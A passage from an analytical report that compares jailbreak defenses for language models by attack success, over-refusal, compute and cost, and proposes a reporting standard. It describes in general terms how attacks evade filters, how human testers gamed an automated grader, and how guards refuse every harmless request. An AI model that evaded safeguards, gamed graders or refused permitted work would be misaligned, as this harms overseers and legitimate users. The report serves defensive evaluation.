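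### Why Prompt Guard's results differ

Prompt Guard's results differ even more between studies. In the 2025 study, it had few false positives on OR-Bench. The published chart gives a rescaled score instead of the rate, but the score implies a rate of about 2.4% if the perplexity filter flagged nothing, and other rates in the paper put the upper limit at about 5%. In Mia and colleagues' agent, the same guard refused every harmless question, so its 0% attack success rate is little evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless questions.

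A different version or threshold could explain a jump from a few percent to 100%, but the choice of harmless questions can't. The 2025 study used Prompt-Guard-86M, a small classifier from Meta, while Mia and colleagues give neither a version nor a threshold when describing their experiments. Prompt Guard also screens for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. If the agent's software treated every instruction from the user as an injection, it would refuse everything, but the paper contains no direct evidence of this.

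Other results suggest that the problem lies in how the defenses were connected to the agent. Prompt Guard's refusals on Qwen took almost as long as full answers. PARDEN has the model repeat its own answer, which shouldn't make a safe answer harmful, yet it raised the share of plain harmful requests that Qwen helped with from 3.7% to 44.3%. The system also refused half of the harmless questions. Self-Reminder and Self-Eval have identical token counts on Qwen to two decimal places, so one row is probably a copying error. The error affects Self-Reminder's first place on Qwen, though probably not by much.

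Robust Aligned also refused every harmless question, but it didn't refuse everything, since jailbreaks still succeeded 6.7% of the time against it on Llama. This defense randomly deletes parts of a prompt and checks whether the model still answers. Deleting part of a one-sentence XSTest question may leave nothing the model can answer, while a long jailbreak may still work after the same treatment. So the defense's over-refusal rate could be much lower on longer requests.

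### Test conditions behind the numbers

Most of the protected models are small, and none is a current frontier model. The robot study used larger models, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Zhang and colleagues warn that larger commercial models may have different trade-offs. A model with stronger safety training would probably give fewer harmful answers for a defense to prevent, but the defense could still produce just as many false positives.

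Many of the attack prompts were also fixed before they reached the defense. In the 2025 study, only three of the nine attacks generated new prompts in response to the guarded system. GCG, for example, optimized its strings against the unprotected model, so it did not search for readable strings that a perplexity filter would miss.

All four teams used language models as judges, but with different standards. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B without any defense answered 7.5% of XSTest's harmful questions, while Mia and colleagues found that it gave harmful help on only 2.5%. The first team counted every harmful question the model failed to reject, while the second counted only concrete, usable help. The second team also ran the model as part of an agent, which may have changed its answers. A five-point difference between defenses in separate studies could therefore come entirely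 from the test setup.

None of the studies measured maintenance. Each tested its defenses in a single period, so no defense had to be retrained for new kinds of attack or adapted to model updates. The studies also don't report how long the teams spent installing and tuning each defense. Prompt Guard's results suggest that this work matters, because an operator who got 100% over-refusal would have to find the fault before using the guard.

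## Weighted scores and expected cost

No defense leads on every measure, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much of a loss on one measure to accept for a gain on another. They can express these tradeoffs as weights in a composite score or as prices in an expected cost.

### How a composite score is built

The first step is to rescale each measure so that the worst defense in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. If lower values are better, as with the ASR, the formula is

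score = (worst − x) / (worst − best),

where x is the defense's own result. In the 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, average ASRs ranged from 13.5% to 30.3%. Prompt Guard's ASR was 16.3%, so its score is (30.3 − 16.3) / (30.3 − 13.5) = 0.83.

The composite score is the average of the rescaled scores. Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to five measures. The table lists the rescaled scores of five of their 13 guards, followed by the composite under three sets of weights:

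| Guard | ASR | Pass rate | Delay | Memory | False positives | Equal weights | 80% on ASR and pass rate | 80% on ASR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | **0.83** | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard on answers | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.80 | **0.87** |
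| WildGuard on answers | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.78 | **0.88** | 0.84 |
| GuardReasoner on answers | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Prompt Guard ranks first with equal weights. The last two columns instead give 80% of the weight to the mean of the two security measures, 10% to efficiency (the mean of delay and memory), and 10% to false positives. With these weights, WildGuard ranks first, GuardReasoner rises from eleventh to a close second, and Prompt Guard falls to eighth.

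All three columns use the same measurements, but WildGuard's lead depends on the pass rate, which favors guards that check answers because it already reflects the model's own refusals. With the 80% weight on ASR alone, SelfDefend comes first and WildGuard drops to seventh, behind Prompt Guard.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indexes that rank countries, calls weights "essentially value judgements", and this applies to equal weights too. Two of Wang and colleagues' five measures concern security, two concern efficiency and one concerns harmless requests, so weighting the measures equally gives these areas 40%, 40% and 20% of the total score.

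Weights also determine how much a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. With equal weights, the full 16.8-point range in ASR counts as much as the full range in GPU memory, so a guard could make up for 1.7 more successful attacks per hundred by saving a tenth of the memory range. Wang and colleagues did not argue for this trade-off, which results from how widely the 13 guards happened to differ.

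### Why the other defenses affect the score

Because the worst and best results define each scale, a defense's score can change when another defense enters or leaves the comparison. Without SmoothLLM, which had the highest ASR, the perplexity filter's 23.9% becomes the worst result, and the ASR score of Llama Guard on answers falls from 0.46 to 0.13. Its composite score falls from 0.79 to 0.73, moving it from second place to fourth.

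Removing one defense from the comparison can even change which of the others ranks first. The perplexity filter has the worst pass rate and the fewest false positives. Removing it while keeping SmoothLLM lowers Prompt Guard's pass-rate score from 0.44 to 0.19, and Llama Guard on answers narrowly takes first place. The choice between those two guards should not depend on how the perplexity filter performed.

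An average can also rank a useless defense first. Suppose Wang and colleagues had included a rule that instantly refuses every request. It would have the best ASR, pass rate, delay and memory use, and the worst false positive rate, for a composite of 0.80. It would also widen the scales, lowering Prompt Guard's composite to 0.76 at most, so the rule would rank first. A geometric mean, such as the USEIndex of Mai and colleagues, avoids this failure because a zero on any measure makes the score zero.

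### The weights in the agent study

Mia and colleagues gave security, utility and efficiency a weight of one third each, but the areas overlap. Their security score averages the rescaled ASR, over-refusal rate and overall accuracy, which is the share of harmful and harmless questions that the system handled correctly. Over-refusal therefore counts three times, since it affects the security score both directly and through accuracy, and it also lowers utility because a refused question scores nothing for helpfulness. ASR has a direct weight of only one ninth in the total.

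The efficiency weights for Qwen are 40% for response time, 30% for total tokens and 30% for reasoning tokens. For Llama, where the team had no count of reasoning tokens, they are 60% for response time and 40% for total tokens. Mia and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within one model.

Under these rules, Prompt Guard scored 43.8 out of 100 on Qwen even though it refused every harmless question. Its efficiency score, about 98, was the highest of all.

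One extreme result also affects the undefended agent's ranking. PARDEN's ASR on Qwen was 44.3%, probably inflated by a setup fault, and the next-highest was 11.5%. Because PARDEN sets the bottom of the scale, the undefended agent's ASR of 3.67% scores 0.92. Without PARDEN, it would score 0.68, and the agent would drop from third place to fifth. The finding that it ranks in the top three on both models therefore depends partly on one doubtful measurement. The OECD handbook warns that extreme values can distort this kind of rescaling.

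Composite scores are still legitimate under the handbook if their makers explain every choice and test how much the results depend on it. By that standard, a ranking of defenses should come with the raw measurements and at least one alternative set of weights.

### Expected cost per request

Expected cost avoids rescaling by expressing everything in one unit, usually money. For an average request, it is

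π × a × H + (1 − π) × f × B + c,

where

- π is the share of requests that are malicious,
- a is the ASR,
- H is the harm from one successful attack,
- f is the over-refusal rate,
- B is the cost of one wrong refusal, and
- c is the cost of the added compute.

Adding a third defense to the comparison does not change the result for the first two.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are malicious. A strict defense has an ASR of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 1%, and a lenient one has 15% and 0.1%. The strict defense lets 5 malicious requests succeed and wrongly refuses about 10,000 harmless ones. The lenient defense lets 15 succeed and wrongly refuses about 1,000. The strict defense therefore prevents 10 more successes but adds about 9,000 wrong refusals. Leaving compute aside, it is the better choice only if a success does more than about 900 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

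In general, the stricter of two defenses is cheaper if

H / B > (1 − π) / π × (f₁ − f₂) / (a₂ − a₁),

where 1 marks the strict defense and 2 the lenient one. The break-even ratio is very sensitive to π. If 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, it falls to about 90, and if 1 in 100,000 is, it rises to about 9,000. Two companies with the same values could therefore reasonably choose different defenses because one attracts more attackers.

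Compute can matter as much as refusals. If the strict defense costs one cent more per request, it adds $10,000 per million requests, or $1,000 for each success it prevents. With B at $1, the break-even harm would rise from $900 to $1,900.

Extra delay, quality loss and maintenance each need their own term in the formula, because any cost left out counts as zero. Maintenance is mostly a fixed cost, so it adds less per request in a large service. A team that costs $1,000,000 a year adds ten cents per request if the service handles ten million requests a year, but only a tenth of a cent if it handles a billion.

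Developers who tune a guard to the best F1 score are treating a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that a guard called Jev had its best F1, 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60. About three quarters of the 970 test prompts were harmful, whereas almost no prompts in ordinary traffic are. According to the paper, a threshold with the best F1 may not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate.

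### The method's origin in intrusion detection

The approach comes from research on intrusion detection. In 2000, Lee, Miller and colleagues divided a detector's costs into development, operation, intrusion damage and response. A year later, Gaffney and Ulvila combined error rates, costs and the frequency of attacks into one expected cost.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain the method in detail. If the operator responds to every alarm and to nothing else, the expected cost per session is

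C × β × p + α × (1 − p),

where p is the share of sessions that are intrusions, β is the share of intrusions that the detector misses and α is its false alarm rate. C is the cost of a missed intrusion divided by the cost of a false alarm. This is the formula for jailbreak defenses with B as the unit of cost and no compute term.

One example uses a simulated Air Force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, and a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. At its best setting, one detector catches 72% of intrusions and raises a false alarm in 0.015% of harmless sessions. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the expected cost per session is 0.009 units with this detector, compared with about 0.033 if the operator has no detector and never responds.

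The full method also lets the operator disregard the detector's output when that lowers expected cost. In the example, this means ignoring every alarm if fewer than about 1 session in 15 million is an intrusion, and treating every session as an intrusion if more than 1 in 140 is. The equivalents for a jailbreak defense would be switching a guard off where attacks almost never happen and refusing everything from an account that sends mostly attacks.

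Ulvila and Gaffney concede that companies rarely share their costs. They suggest estimating the cost of a false alarm from the steps taken to respond to it, including slower service for users during the investigation. For missed intrusions, they say industry surveys can give a range of costs but consider an organization's own records better. They use cost ratios of 500 and 1,000 for illustration. In the jailbreak example, the lenient defense would have the lower expected cost at 500 and the strict one at 1,000, so a rough guess at the ratio may not be enough to choose between them.

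Later work also used a common unit. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) measures resources, labor and attacks in dollars. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does the same for an AI agent that schedules machine maintenance. The attacks it studies are false sensor readings and instructions hidden in documents. These are not strictly jailbreaks, but the same accounting applies to jailbreak defenses. *ConfGuard* assigns a cost of $50,000 to a missed failure, $200 to unnecessary maintenance, and $45 to each decision the defense refers to a human planner, for half an hour of the planner's time.

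With the defense, an average decision costs $6.90 when there is no attack and $55 under a combined attack. Without the defense, the attack raises the average cost to $1,065. Even if the undefended agent cost nothing in normal operation, the defense would lower the average cost once attackers targeted more than about 0.7% of decisions.

The study also shows how omitting a cost can mislead. When attackers manipulated only the sensors, the undefended agent appeared to cost $0 per decision because it never acted on the sensor-based forecast and the cost model excluded the inspections the agent ordered.

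### Harm that is hard to price

The most serious difficulty is rare but enormous harm, such as help with a biological weapon. Ulvila and Gaffney mention a missile launch and a power-grid shutdown as possible results of a missed intrusion, and put them into the same formula. But nobody has good data on how often a successful jailbreak would lead to a catastrophe, and the assumed rate can determine the result.

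Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in damage. If one successful jailbreak in a million led to it, the catastrophe would add $10,000 to the average harm H. If one in 10,000 did, it would add $1 million. With B at $1, both figures favor the strict defense over the lenient one. But refusing every request becomes cheaper than the strict defense once H exceeds about $198,000, so the higher figure would favor closing the service. A constant B is also unrealistic in that case, because users who lose the whole service lose much more than $1 per request.

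Supporters of the method can answer that a developer cannot avoid weighing successful jailbreaks against wrong refusals. Choosing the strict defense in the example implies that a successful jailbreak is at least as bad as 900 wrong refusals, even if nobody writes that number down. A break-even calculation also doesn't require a full estimate of the harm, since the developer only has to judge whether it is above or below one figure. This works well when the harm is clearly on one side of that figure, but poorly when plausible estimates fall on both sides.

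Another option is to keep catastrophic harm out of the trade-off. The OECD handbook advises against averaging when a gain on one goal should not make up for a loss on another. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) follows this logic by requiring the developer to show that expected large-scale harm stays below a set threshold. The developer could then choose the least burdensome safeguards that meet the threshold. They would not have to weigh a catastrophe against wrong refusals, but they would still have to estimate the expected harm.

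### Attackers who respond to the defense

The formula treats π and a as fixed, although both can change once attackers encounter the defense. If attackers adapt and double the strict defense's ASR to 10%, it prevents only 5 successful attacks per million requests, and the break-even ratio doubles from about 900 to about 1,800. If half of them give up instead, the ratio falls from about 900 to about 720.

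The benefit of a lower ASR depends even more on what makes attackers stop. If every attacker keeps trying until one attempt works, all of them succeed against both defenses, and the strict one only raises the average number of attempts from about 7 to 20. If the company bans accounts after five attempts, and attempts are independent, 23% of attackers succeed against the strict defense and 56% against the lenient one.

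Cavusoglu and Raghunathan made this objection to cost-based tuning of detectors. *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004) points out that decision theory assumes a firm's choices do not influence attackers, while game theory models their response. Their earlier paper, *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), found that firms usually have lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often makes the detector too strict or too lenient. But game theory requires estimates of what each kind of user gains and loses, which are harder to obtain than the probability of an attack. When the two methods recommend similar settings, firms have the same or lower costs with decision theory.

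A 2007 reply, *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, argues that decision analysis can handle strategic opponents equally well in many settings. For jailbreak defenses, that would mean forecasting π and a for each defense after attackers adjust to it, instead of using the ASR from a fixed set of attacks.

Some attackers may try to make a defense expensive to run. Arunkumar and colleagues found that manipulated sensor readings could force their defense to refer 96% of decisions to a human, at a cost of $43 per decision in staff time. The agent made no harmful decisions, so an ASR would not reflect this cost.

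Measuring attackers' effort directly would address part of the problem. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) discounts attacks that need more queries, but by at most 20%, so a success after many attempts still counts almost as much as an immediate one. In the safety case, red-team members try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many each person obtains against the time spent. The developer then adjusts the curves for measures such as account bans. Converting the time spent into expected harm remains difficult. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

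## Proposals for what a cost report should contain

Comparing defenses by weighted scores or expected cost requires measuring every cost on the same system. Several researchers and companies have proposed what to measure, but each proposal leaves out some costs.

### Measures and guides

Wang and colleagues come closest to proposing a reporting standard. Their Security-Efficiency-Utility framework has five measures: ASR and guard pass rate for security, extra delay and GPU memory for efficiency, and the false positive rate for utility. The definitions are precise enough for another team to repeat the measurements. The framework omits answer quality and maintenance. Leaving out quality makes sense for guards that only allow or block, but Wang and colleagues also applied the framework to SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt and can make answers worse.

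In their selection guide, Zhang and colleagues recommend a perplexity filter for general-purpose assistants, output checks such as Llama Guard for consumer apps with moderate risk, Self-Defend where safety matters most, and SmoothLLM where attackers are sophisticated and delay matters little. Starting from the developer's main constraint is sensible, but the evidence for some of the choices is thin. With Llama Guard, the share of unsafe questions answered fell only from 7.5% to 6% on Llama and rose from 11% to 13% on Gemma. The advice on SmoothLLM concerns jailbreaks, which the team did not test.

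The same paper shows why a report should include raw counts. XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions, but the paper reverses these numbers. It also says the set of ordinary questions contains 1,000, but the published refusal rates mostly rise in steps of about 0.4 percentage points, which fits a sample of about 254. For a refusal rate of 1.6%, the 95% interval would be about 0.4% to 4% with 254 questions and 0.9% to 2.6% with 1,000.

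After the first tests of Fable 5, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* called on evaluators to report how much of a model's capability its users receive, as well as its peak score. The article adds that a score measured without the classifiers describes a model the public can't use. That matters to someone choosing a model, but the score without the classifiers is still needed to calculate how much they lower performance.

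MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap", which is the share of safe answers under normal conditions minus the share under attack. In MLCommons' example, a model that drops from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 points. The gap alone can favor a worse model. A model that drops from 50% to 45% has a gap of 5 points, although it is less safe than the first model in both conditions, and a model that refuses everything has a gap of zero.

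An ASR is also hard to interpret without knowing the type of attack and the effort behind it. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks. Their success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. The research organization FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models this way. A price is easier to relate to real attackers than a success rate, but it can fall quickly once someone publishes a cheap method.

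### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

An ASR counts a trivial success and a dangerous one equally. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale to distinguish them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the work includes finding a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. The draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 covers only cybersecurity. Evaluators would score four factors (capability gain beyond existing tools, range of tasks, ease of use in an attack and ease of discovery), add the scores and convert the sum into a level. Each level is several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators can raise the level if the sum understates the risk, for example because no quick fix exists, but can't lower it.

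The rating depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would get a zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

As with other composite scores, adding these scores can rank a less dangerous technique above a more dangerous one. If all four scales run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a well-known, easy technique that helps only a little with a few kinds of attack could score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. A secret, laborious technique that greatly helps experts with many kinds of attack could score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. Evaluators could correct this by raising the second technique's rating, but only if they noticed the problem.

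The scale does not measure how a defense affects harmless users, so it could only supplement the ASR in a cost report. It would still be useful, because successful jailbreaks differ a lot in how much they help an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreak techniques reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, so an attacker using the second technique would get a much weaker model.

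### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

A system card is the natural place for a cost report, since developers already publish one with a new model. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits on AI development in the card for Fable 5, and Fortune (2026) reported researchers' complaints about them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company revised the card on June 11, two days after launch, and noted that an earlier version had described the initial form of those safeguards. Dated entries like this let readers tell which version of a system was measured.

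In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that the safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Even without rates, this ranking could help a security team whose harmless work keeps getting blocked. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but critical is the top level of the draft scale, so this doesn't rule out a jailbreak one level down.

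Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's claim that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. Anthropic could support this claim about quality loss by publishing both models' scores on tasks that trigger no classifier.

### A minimum set of fields

The table below combines these proposals and fills the gaps between them. "Added" marks what none of the proposals includes.

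| Field | Error it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Attack set, number of attempts, hours or money spent | Comparing a weak test with a strong one | Cisco for attack type, FAR.AI for the attacker's spending |
| ASR with and without the defense, with counts and a 95% interval | Crediting the defense with the model's own refusals, or ranking defenses by chance | *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* for the comparison; counts and interval added |
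| Over-refusal on ordinary and on borderline requests | Missing a defense that rarely affects the average user but blocks a whole profession | Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
| Task scores, with refusals and fallbacks shown separately | Counting a refusal twice, or crediting one model with another's answers | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Median and 99th percentile delay on harmless requests that get an answer | Letting quick refusals or a good average hide slow answers | Wang and colleagues for average delay; the rest added |
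| Compute as a share of what the undefended model uses | Mistaking a saving over an older defense for a low cost | Sharma and colleagues report it this way; the requirement is added |
| Staff hours, spending and retrainings over a stated period | Treating the defense as finished at release | Added |

All the entries should describe the same version of the system with the same thresholds and other settings, and the developer should say how it chose those settings. Sharma and colleagues explained how they chose the thresholds for their chemical-weapons classifiers. They limited the false positive rate to 5% on single-turn WildChat conversations, and they limited the increase in that rate to 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 percentage points on OR-Bench. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks.

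The tests should also cover the whole deployed system. In Sharma and colleagues' human testing, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed that error.

### The fields for three real defenses

The entries below come from the two papers on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's announcements and, for one cell, Vals AI. "Empty" means the papers and announcements give no figure.

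| Field | Constitutional Classifiers (2025), chemical-weapons version | Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), final system | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack set and effort | 5,681 automated attempts | 198,000 human attempts, 1,736 hours | Over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty (June) |
| Attack success with the defense | 4.4% | 1 serious vulnerability | Under 1% for one technique (July) |
| Attack success without it | 86% | Empty | Empty |
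| 95% interval | Error bars in a chart | Empty | Empty |
| Over-refusal, ordinary requests | 0.38 points added | 0.05% of queries flagged | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions (June) |
| Over-refusal, borderline requests | 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions flagged | Empty | Empty |
| Task scores | Empty | Empty | Science test: 93% with fallback answers, 56% without (Vals AI, June) |
| Median and 99th percentile delay | Empty | Empty | Empty |
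| Compute | 23.7%, estimated from prices | About 1%, for a different Claude model | Empty |
| Staff hours and retraining | Empty | Empty | Safeguards staff doubled before launch, no hours |

The delay row is empty, although an operator could fill it from ordinary server logs. The Fable 5 column mixes entries from before and after the July classifier, so it doesn't describe any single system.

Some of the missing intervals are easy to calculate. One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts gives a 95% interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts. That range includes the older classifiers' rate of 0.0187.

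For the 2025 version, the figure of 4.4% of 5,681 attempts would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point if the attempts were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because all the attempts targeted the same ten questions and many used the same techniques. A report should therefore include the number of different questions and techniques the attempts covered.

### Objections

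A median delay or an overall refusal rate is much less useful to an attacker than information Anthropic has already disclosed. Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to the people attacking it and published the rules for the chemical-weapons classifiers, though they withheld some details for security. A breakdown of successful attacks by topic is riskier because it reveals the weakest area, so a company worried about helping attackers could show it only to government testers and publish the total. The report doesn't need to include working jailbreaks, and publishing a technique raises its severity on Anthropic's own scale because attackers can find it more easily.

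Traffic data are confidential, but companies can publish refusal rates without revealing any individual conversation, and Anthropic has published several. Outsiders can't check these rates, so a company should also report results on a public collection of conversations such as WildChat. Another option is to publish anonymously, as in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which omits the names of the systems it covers. Readers still learn that no system earned the top safety grade, but customers can't use the results to choose a system.

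Evaluators have confidential data too. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the private questions. Exempting approved evaluators from data retention would solve this problem, but Anthropic would have less information if someone misused the exemption.

Expense is a stronger objection for small teams, most of which can't afford thousands of hours of human attacks. The other fields take much less work. AlpacaEval, XSTest's harmless questions and OR-Bench's hard subset have about 2,055 prompts in total. At the 12.5 seconds per answer that Zhang and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B, running them one at a time, with and without a fast defense, would take about 14 hours. With SmoothLLM, it would take about 50 hours. A language model can label the answers as refusals or non-refusals,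 and Zhang and colleagues checked 200 of these labels by hand. Recording staff hours only requires a time log. A team that can't afford human attackers can write "not tested" in that field, which is better than leaving it out.

Developers can also game any table, for example by tuning a defense to the published harmless prompts or choosing attacks that it handles well. Sharma and colleagues saw similar behavior among their human testers, who earned more when an automated grader found more harmful detail in the answers. The most successful testers mainly exploited the grader, by getting very long answers or by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless.

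Reporting all the fields together exposes the crudest tricks. A system that refuses more requests to lower its attack success rate will have a higher over-refusal rate, and one that sends difficult requests to a weaker model will have more fallbacks. Choosing favorable tests is harder to detect. Outsiders can best guard against it by rerunning the public tests and adding private ones that the developer has never seen.
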